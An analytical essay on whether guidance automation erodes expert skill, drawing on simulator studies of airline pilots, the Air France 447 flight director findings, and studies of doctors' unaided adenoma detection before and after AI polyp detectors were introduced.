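The assembly experiments lasted days or weeks, too short to show whether guided work weakens a skill over a career. Many airline pilots have worked with guidance for decades. Their main guidance system is the flight director, a display that shows how far to raise or lower the nose (pitch) and how far to tilt the wings (bank). Because the pilot still moves the controls, the flight director is the cockpit system most similar to assembly guidance that displays an arrow over the next bolt.

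### Following the bars

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, explains how the flight director works on an Airbus A330. A computer calculates how to reach or hold the flight path the crew has selected, and moves two bars on the pilot's main display. The horizontal bar guides pitch and the vertical bar guides bank. If the horizontal bar is above the aeroplane symbol, the pilot raises the nose until the two meet. When the bars form a centred cross, the aeroplane is following the calculated path.

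Without the flight director's bars, pilots fly on "raw data". They scan the instruments, looking from one to the next, and work out the pitch and bank themselves. To level off at 5,000 feet, for example, a pilot has to watch how quickly the altitude is changing and start lowering the nose before the aeroplane gets there. With the flight director on, the bar moves down at the right moment and the pilot only has to follow it.

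| | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out pitch and bank | Computer | Computer | Pilot |
| Moves the controls | Computer | Pilot | Pilot |

The flight director's bars are useful only if the active mode matches what the pilot intends to do. If the computer is set to climb and the pilot wants to stay level, keeping the cross centred will take the aeroplane to the wrong altitude. The display shows the active mode in abbreviated form. According to the manuals BEA cites, crews should check it, keep watching speed and altitude, and switch the flight director off if they don't intend to follow it.

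### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 89 per cent of them in aeroplanes with a flight director. All said they had practised flying on raw data a good deal in early training. Eleven still flew at least sometimes with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever switched both off to stay in practice.

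The pilots flew into Memphis, an airport most of them didn't know. A second pilot sat beside them and did what they asked, but did not point out problems. Casner and colleagues counted an error if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

During the arrival, each pilot had to keep to nine courses, speeds and altitudes in each condition, making 144 per condition for the whole group. They missed 5 on autopilot, 16 by hand with the flight director and 13 on raw data. The differences were not statistically significant. On the approach to the runway, the few pilots who strayed from the radio beams noticed quickly and correctly broke off the landing.

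The only clear difference was in the missed approach, when the pilot gives up the landing and climbs away. Pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two manual conditions and only 2 in the other. The table in the paper appears to put the 12 under raw data, but a sentence in the text reverses the two conditions. If the table is right, pilots had real trouble with speed when they flew the busiest phase without guidance. The lack of a flight director may not be the reason, though, because pilots flying on raw data also had to set the engine thrust by hand.

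Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were largely intact, if a little rusty. That seems fair for most of the flight, though 16 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate decline. The pilots also did better than one would expect from Bainbridge's argument that an expert's physical skills fade without use.

### Losing track of the flight

Pilots did worse when Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which stores the route, switches to each new leg and shows the aeroplane's position on a map. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised.

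| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point for breaking off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. The errors came from losing track of where the aeroplane was and what had to happen next, not from forgetting procedures, since nearly every pilot could still work the old equipment. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

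Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that normally identify such faults.

| Number of pilots, out of 16 | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading | All airspeeds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

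The pilots noticed the problem easily, but 12 of the 16 still left their altitude, including all five who didn't check another altimeter and seven of the 11 who did. Those 12 followed the faulty altimeter and disregarded the flight director, which was right. So pilots with thousands of hours of experience using a flight director don't always follow it, and distrusting the guidance can also be a mistake.

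### Where the pilots' minds were

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally or something else. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, 12 per cent with the flight director and 7 per cent on raw data. Such mind-wandering had no significant relation to how well they kept to their course, altitude and speed.

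Pilots whose minds wandered more did worse on the harder mental tasks. They made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills by following the flight while the computer navigates, for instance by checking each new course against the chart, and that pilots who let their thoughts drift lose the skills because they miss that practice.

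This is plausible, but the data fit other explanations too. An easily distracted pilot may navigate worse without having lost any skill. The correlations are also imprecise, because with 16 pilots a measured value of 0.56 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The experiment also didn't measure skill loss directly, because these pilots hadn't taken the same tests earlier in their careers. Finding the point to break off an approach may always have been harder than holding an altitude. Better evidence on forgetting comes from a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch's team trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly. However, these people had stopped flying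 altogether, whereas airline pilots spend hundreds of hours a year watching a computer fly the plane.

### Recent practice and total experience

An experienced pilot can have very little recent practice at flying by hand. According to the BEA, the copilot who was flying Air France 447 when it got into trouble over the Atlantic in 2009 had flown 191 hours in the previous three months but made only seven landings, or about one every 27 hours. A short-haul pilot who takes turns landing with a colleague on two-hour flights would make about 48 in the same number of hours. Landings are only a rough measure of manual flying, but they are among the few times most airline pilots fly by hand.

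Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. Casner and colleagues consider their own results consistent with this study, in which pilots were also rusty but made few serious errors.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach on raw data and measured how far each strayed from the radio beams. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and a pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor of performance. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than time since flight school, total flying hours or hours on the same type of aeroplane. On this evidence, a captain with 15,000 hours and two landings a month may well fly a less accurate approach by hand than a copilot with 3,000 hours and 20 landings a month.

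Both studies link manual flying skill to recent practice, but they have different weaknesses. Ebbatson's pilots had some choice over how often they flew by hand, and the more skilled may have done it more, in which case skill would lead to practice as well as result from it. A comparison of fleets is less affected by this problem, because long-haul routes offer few landings even to a keen pilot. But long-haul pilots may also differ in age, the aeroplanes they are used to or how well they have slept.

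Random selection makes the 126 pilots representative of those they came from, but it doesn't make the long-haul pilots similar to the short-haul ones. That would require randomly assigning pilots to fleets, which no airline is likely to do. Testing pilots just before they move to long-haul and again a year later would be a good substitute, especially if colleagues who didn't move were tested at the same times.

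In an earlier experiment, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared 57 Airbus pilots, some with high levels of practice and training and others with low levels of both. The two groups' performance on a raw-data approach differed significantly. Because practice and training varied together, an airline could not tell from this result whether to offer more hand flying or better courses.

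The standard used to judge pilots also affects how alarming such results look. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots fell below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's licence, although they rated their own skills highly. Casner's pilots look better partly because the researchers used a more lenient standard, under which a pilot could drift 250 feet from an assigned altitude without making an error.

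### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit. Just after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off and the copilot in the right-hand seat took over. Within a minute the aeroplane was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It fell into the sea a little over three minutes later, and everyone on board died.

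The flight director needs at least two air-data sources that the computer classes as valid. When the airspeed readings disagreed, its bars disappeared. Unlike the autopilot, the flight director stayed switched on, and the bars came back by themselves as soon as two sources had agreed for about a second. The BEA reconstructed what the bars showed.

| Time | Bars | Vertical target | What was happening |
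|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Shown | Hold cruise altitude | Autopilot off at 2:10:05; copilot starts pulling the nose up |
| 2:10:08–2:10:17 | Gone | – | Nose keeps rising; stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 2:10:17–2:10:21 | Shown | Return to cruise altitude | Aeroplane climbing |
| 2:10:21–2:10:26 | Gone | – | Climb reaches about 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:26–2:10:36 | Shown | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute | Copilot lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
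| 2:10:36–2:10:47 | Gone, except for one second | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | Climb continues more slowly |
| 2:10:47–2:11:40 | Shown | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute | Continuous stall warning from 2:10:51; aeroplane peaks at about 38,000 feet, then falls |

After that, the bars were almost always gone, but at 2:12:52 they reappeared for six seconds and again indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute.

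The flight director is very unlikely to have started the climb, since the nose was rising while its bars were not displayed. BEA attributes the pilot's first pull on the controls mainly to surprise and gives several possible reasons why the pulling continued, such as attention to the aeroplane's rolling. According to a simulation, the aeroplane would have rolled gradually to the left if nobody had touched the controls, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

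The flight director bars may have mattered more after they reappeared. The cruise-altitude target was gone, and the new target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. The aeroplane had been climbing at that rate a few seconds earlier, so the computer seems to have adopted the climb that the copilot had begun. The horizontal bar first indicated that the nose should be lowered, which the copilot was already doing, and then that it should be raised, just when the other copilot wanted to descend.

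The last long appearance of the flight director bars was the most dangerous. For 49 seconds, the stall warning sounded while the flight director was set for a climb, although a pilot has to lower the nose to get out of a stall. BEA writes that the bars could have prompted the copilot to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up, which is also the pitch in the stall procedure for take-off. The copilot kept the nose close to the bar, on average slightly above it. Neither pilot mentioned the change of mode, and the copilot may have thought the bars were still guiding the plane back to its cruise altitude.

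### What the investigators concluded

The BEA thinks the flight director probably influenced the copilot, but it is not certain that the crew followed the bars during the stall warning, or even noticed them appear and disappear. The recorder did not store the bars' positions, so the investigators had to calculate them with only partial knowledge of one of the airspeeds. For some periods, they could establish only the highest position the bar could have had.

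BEA lists the flight director as one of six possible reasons why the crew did not respond to the stall warning. It does not include the flight director in the main sequence of events, which runs from the blocked tubes through the copilot's inputs to the crew's failure to recognise the stall. *Final verdict on Air France 447* (Popham, 2012), a newspaper report, went further and blamed "the failure of the flight director". BEA instead questioned the design logic of the system, which the bars had followed when they reappeared.

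If the copilot followed the bars, it was a commission error, because the stall warning contradicted them. The error would be understandable. BEA points out that bars that vanish when the data are bad seem trustworthy when they return. The stall warning had already sounded twice for about a second, and crews in earlier incidents had often doubted it too. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires crews to switch the flight director off, but neither copilot called for the procedure. The crews in the earlier incidents BEA studied hadn't carried out the emergency version of it either.

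BEA recommended that European regulators consider requiring crews to switch the flight director back on themselves after it disappears. It also asked for a review of the display so that, during a stall warning, the bars either vanish or show the right response. A simulator experiment could test how much this would help by giving crews the same failure, with the bars either returning or staying off, and timing how soon they lower the nose.

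Neither copilot in the accident had been trained in flight to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. They had practised stalls at low altitude. Many people cite the accident as a case of lost flying skills, but for this skill, never-skilling describes the problem better than skill loss. More hand-flown landings might have made the copilots more confident, but would not have taught them how an aeroplane handles at 35,000 feet.

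Casner's pilots faced a similar failure in the simulator, and 15 of the 16 followed the false airspeeds until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as the Air France copilot should have done, but half the group set off the warning at least four times before they had the problem under control. The pilots also had the advantage of knowing they were in an experiment.

### Guidance on manual practice

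*Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration still lists as active, asks airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, occasionally for whole departures and arrivals and possibly for an entire flight. It says pilots should practise with different combinations of automation, and sometimes with the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust all off. The captain decides when this is sensible, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

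Being able to switch off the flight director is important. Casner and colleagues think that following its bars by hand, the usual form of practice among the pilots they studied, probably doesn't keep scanning sharp. Pilots who follow the bars practise moving the controls but not deciding where to move them. Even raw-data flying leaves out navigation if the computer still supplies the route and the map, so pilots need to practise that too.

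The FAA counts mental skills as part of manual flying. It also warns that familiar exercises may not show a pilot's real ability, and suggests surprise exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director or automatic thrust. For long-haul flights with extra pilots on board, it wants airlines to make sure every pilot regularly gets time at the controls. Haslbeck and Hoermann go further, suggesting that pilots fly both short-haul and long-haul or switch between them more often.

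The FAA's advice on manual flying isn't binding, though US rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manoeuvres by hand, including recovery from a stall and flight without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA also doesn't say how much practice is enough, and it advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless an airline has validated scientific evidence for them.

There is little evidence that the FAA's guidance works. The FAA bases it on studies of accidents and incidents and on expert recommendations, and cites no trial in which some pilots got more manual practice than others. The studies of recent practice make a benefit likely, at least for flying an accurate approach. They provide less evidence about navigation and diagnosis, where Casner's pilots had the most trouble. Those who sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no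 better with the three faults than those who didn't, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues also propose that pilots follow the automation more actively, for example by working out when to start the descent and comparing their answer with the computer's. This would give pilots practice on every flight without switching the automation off. But Casner and colleagues doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails.

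An airline could test both ideas by randomly assigning pilots to three groups. One would fly two extra raw-data approaches a month in the simulator, another would make its own calculations on every flight, and the third would carry on as usual. All three would take the same tests at the start and a year later, with separate scores for hand control, navigation and diagnosis. With about 63 pilots in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups. The tests should include some failures that none of the pilots have practised, since a pilot who has rehearsed a fault may recognise it without having become better at diagnosing others.

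## Colonoscopy before and after AI assistance

Casner's pilots had no earlier test results for comparison. Better records exist for colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the inside of the large intestine with a camera on a flexible tube, because many clinics count what their doctors find. A Polish team used such counts to compare the same doctors' unaided work before and after an AI tool for detecting precancerous growths was introduced. When working without the tool, the doctors found these growths in fewer patients after its introduction than before.

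### Green boxes and the detection rate

The doctor pushes the tube to the far end of the colon and then inspects the wall while withdrawing it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes how one detector works. The camera image passes through a second device, where a neural network picks out areas with the shape and structure of a polyp, a growth on the wall. A green box appears around each area on the monitor in real time. The doctor decides whether each one is a polyp and whether to remove it.

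Doctors miss polyps either because the polyp never comes into view or because they don't recognise it on the screen, as *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* explains. The green box that AI draws around a suspected polyp can help only with the second problem. Many boxes are also false alarms. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, cite counts of 26 or 27 false alarms per examination, most of them brief.

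The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Guidelines set a minimum of 25 per cent. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, and GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes ten-year data in which the lower risk persisted.

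The rate also depends on the patients. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 per cent of younger ones. A falling rate can therefore mean that doctors are missing more adenomas or that their patients have fewer.

### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced a detector in November and December 2021. Because of a trial at these centres, the detector switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the detector arrived, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after its arrival to give the doctors time to get used to it.

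All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| | Before the detector | Afterwards, detector off | Afterwards, detector on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. This is a relative drop of 21 per cent, with an interval of roughly 6 to 34 per cent calculated from the counts. Chance alone would rarely produce such a drop, but the true drop could be anywhere from slight to severe.

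The drop did not extend to advanced adenomas or cancers. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before the detector was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. They found six cancers before and eight after. They may have missed mainly the less dangerous adenomas, but these numbers are too small to rule out a sizeable change in detection in either direction.

### What else changed that winter

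Centres were not randomly assigned to receive the detector, and the study had no comparison centres without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, points out that trends over time, a different mix of patients or the season could also explain the result.

Assigning the detector to examinations by date was a good design choice because doctors could not save difficult patients for the days when it was on. This makes the second and third columns of the table comparable with each other, but it doesn't make either comparable with the first.

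The largest known change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were not necessarily busier, since they had stopped doing the screening examinations, which the study didn't count. But patients who had been waiting may have been less urgent cases, with fewer adenomas. If the doctors did hurry, they would have spent less time withdrawing the tube, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times.

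The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. However, the adjustment only grouped ages as under 60 or 60 and over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

An earlier randomised trial of the same device found a relative gain of about 20 per cent in the detection rate. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had worked as well as before when the detector was on, the rate in those examinations should have risen to about 34 per cent, but it was 25.3 per cent. If instead the new patients had fewer adenomas, so that doctors working as well as before would find them in 22.4 per cent of unaided examinations, a 20 per cent gain would bring the rate to 26.9 per cent, close to the actual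 figure. A change in patients therefore fits the data rather well. So does a general decline in how carefully the doctors searched, if it occurred with the detector on or off and the detector made up for part of it.

A general trend over time seems less likely to explain so large a drop. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), a much larger American study, found that the detection rate at 97 hospitals without a detector fell by only 0.7 points between the two periods compared. The rate at four small Polish centres could vary more than that, especially in a winter when their patients changed.

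### Which doctors declined

Budzyń and colleagues included only doctors who worked in both periods, so the drop can't come from good doctors leaving. Most doctors had a lower detection rate afterwards, and only four had a higher one. The individual figures are imprecise because the average doctor did only 42 unaided examinations before and 34 after. With so few examinations, a doctor whose true rate stayed at 28 per cent could easily appear to gain or lose as much as 20 points. The number of doctors whose rates fell is better evidence of a real drop, but a change in patients would also have lowered most doctors' rates.

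The decline was also steeper among the women doctors. The five women's adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4, which is not a statistically significant change. By the counts, the women account for about two thirds of the shortfall in adenoma cases. There is no obvious reason why a detector would affect women so much more, and with only five of them, the difference may be due to something else about their patients or clinics.

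The centres differed in a similar way. The highest rate fell from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent and the next highest from 29.4 to 21.0, while the other two fell by about one and four points. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the highest rates fell most, but it explains the overall drop only if the combined rate for the four centres had been unusually high that autumn.

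### Over-reliance, or a different use of attention

The result surprised Romańczyk, according to Fortune (2025). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a decision aid come to rely on it too much and are then less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite a mammogram experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

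A few months is a very short time for doctors with 28 years of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Airline pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill through years of automation. It seems more plausible that the doctors searched less carefully, with complacency from the days with the detector carrying over to the days without it. That habit might disappear within weeks, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

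Barkun and colleagues' interviews with 13 Canadian doctors fit the over-reliance explanation less well. Early-career doctors relied on the detector most and often responded to every box it drew. Most late-career doctors distrusted it, found the boxes distracting and stopped using it. The Polish doctors were also mostly veterans, but they could not choose when the detector was on. Thirteen interviews are also too few to establish what veterans generally do.

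The journal's commentary, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue instead that doctors may shift their effort from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary in a medical magazine, similarly describes the change as an evolution of expertise.

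If doctors had used the spared effort to expose more of the colon wall, however, they should have found more adenomas, with or without a detector. The Polish doctors found fewer in both cases. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record detection rates with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular work or simulator sessions with AI off, advice that doesn't depend on their interpretation.

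In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say the study was meant to generate hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. Mori later told Lenharo that there is no established way to prevent such a loss (*Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026).

### Results from Norway, Japan and Kraków

Mori also co-wrote the most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 examinations in total, first without a detector, then with one, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

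| | Before | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the detector was removed than before it was introduced. Three of the experienced doctors improved and three declined. The interval for their change still includes a drop of about five points, so the Norwegian and Polish results overlap.

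Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the detector on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian study might also have missed a loss because it left out polyps under 5 mm, which are probably the easiest to overlook. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the detector, so they may never have relied on it. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had on average about 17 more months of practice than in the first, which could hide a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

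Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital with detectors in half of its examination rooms. Its doctors alternated between aided and unaided examinations, as the Polish doctors did, but for three years. In 4,712 matched examinations by 53 doctors, unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent. This is evidence against a lasting loss of skill from mixed use, though three years of ordinary practice could have offset a loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the detector. It also describes the Polish decline as strongest among less experienced doctors, although the Polish study included none.

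In Kraków, Orzeszko and colleagues tested for never-skilling, in which people who train with automation fail to learn the skill themselves. They compared three doctors who had trained with a detector with three who had trained without one. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the doctors who had trained with the detector found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also took about a minute longer to withdraw the colonoscope. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught those doctors to look thoroughly.

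The comparison is effectively between two groups of three doctors, so the difference is less certain than the 6,000 examinations make it look. If doctors' true rates vary with a standard deviation of five points, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by this much about one time in five. The result doesn't dispel the worry that a detector could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone removes the detector. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial that raised this worry.

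A better test would randomly assign centres to start using a detector now or six months later, and compare their unaided examinations over the same months. Any change in season or national policy would then affect both groups. Detecting a six-point drop would take at least 820 unaided examinations per group, and more in practice, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

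### Where doctors look

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues. With the detector on, doctors' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance over the image, and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that doctors wait for the detector's boxes instead of searching systematically.

Less eye movement doesn't necessarily mean a worse search, since someone who knows where to look may need fewer glances. In *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 papers, Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) report, however, that certain gaze patterns are associated with higher polyp detection.

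If the boxes narrow the search, doctors should miss more of what the detector doesn't mark, as surgeons with an overlay missed an unexpected screw. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suspect this happened in Japan, where doctors found more cancers and high-grade adenomas without the detector than with it. They suggest that the detector distracts doctors with trivial growths.

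The Japanese team reports in *Reply to Henry and East* that doctors found cancer in 1.8 per cent of examinations without the detector and 0.7 per cent with it. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so the team thinks differences between the patients are a more likely explanation than missed cancers. The percentages don't match the counts, however. The reply lists 31 cancers without the detector, which is 1.3 per cent of 2,356 examinations instead of the stated 1.8, and 79 high-grade adenomas, which is 3.4 per cent instead of the stated 4.6. Unless the percentages refer to a smaller number of examinations, the difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears (79 compared with 72) and the difference in cancers shrinks.

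In the American study, which was larger, the detector's availability had no significant effect on how often doctors found cancers or sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook. This is some evidence that the detector does not harmfully narrow doctors' search while it is on. For a narrower search to explain the Polish drop, doctors would also have to keep searching less on days when the detector is off. To test this, researchers would have to track the same doctors' eyes during unaided examinations before a detector arrives and again after several months of alternating between aided and unaided work.

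### When the gain outweighs the loss

Suppose the detector raises the detection rate by g points when it is on, compared with the rate before anyone had it, and lowers it by l points when it is off. If a share s of examinations takes place without it, the average change is

(1 − s) · g − s · l

and the detector does more good than harm as long as s is below g ÷ (g + l).

In the Polish study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points after AI assistance was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised detection by an average of 8.1 points, but warn that this figure may be too high. If the doctors in a trial alternate between examinations with and without AI, their unaided work may already have suffered, and the measured difference would include that loss as well as the true gain. If the loss were 6.0 points, the true gain would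 be only 2.1.

| Change in the detection rate, in points | 10% without | 25% without | 50% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 8.1, no loss | +7.3 | +6.1 | +4.1 |
| Gain of 8.1, loss of 6.0 | +6.7 | +4.6 | +1.1 |
| Gain of 2.1, loss of 6.0 | +1.3 | +0.1 | −2.0 |
| Polish figures as they stand | −3.4 | −3.8 | −4.6 |

In the second row, the detector helps on average as long as doctors do less than 57 per cent of their examinations without it. In the third row, the limit is only 26 per cent. In the last row, the detector never helps, because the Polish doctors' rate was lower than before even with it on. The whole drop is attributed to the detector in that row, though the change in patients may have caused some or all of it.

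The American study avoids the problem with the trials, because the doctors in its comparison group had no detector to rely on. The detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 hospitals that received a detector, a change 4.9 points better than at the other hospitals. That difference includes any loss in examinations where doctors left the detector off, but the study couldn't measure the loss separately because it had no record of which examinations used the detector. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports a survey in which about three quarters of the doctors said they used the detector in more than 80 per cent of screening and follow-up examinations. So where doctors use a detector most of the time, the net effect on the detection rate is probably positive.

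Experienced doctors may gain less from the detector. A German trial with 914 patients, summarised by ReachMD, found no significant improvement among experienced doctors in private practices. If g is close to zero for them, even a small loss on days without the detector would make using it harmful on balance.

Detection rates also count all adenomas equally. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* attributes the gain in trials mainly to very small growths, few of which would ever become dangerous. No randomised trial has yet shown that detectors reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

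The formula assumes that the loss stays the same however rarely doctors work unaided, though the loss may well grow as they get less practice. With a gain of 2.1 points and a loss of 20, a clinic that does only 2 per cent of its examinations without the detector would still raise its average, since the loss would lower that average by just 0.4 points. But a doctor who moved from there to a clinic without a detector would have the full 20-point loss with every patient, at least until they regained their old way of searching.
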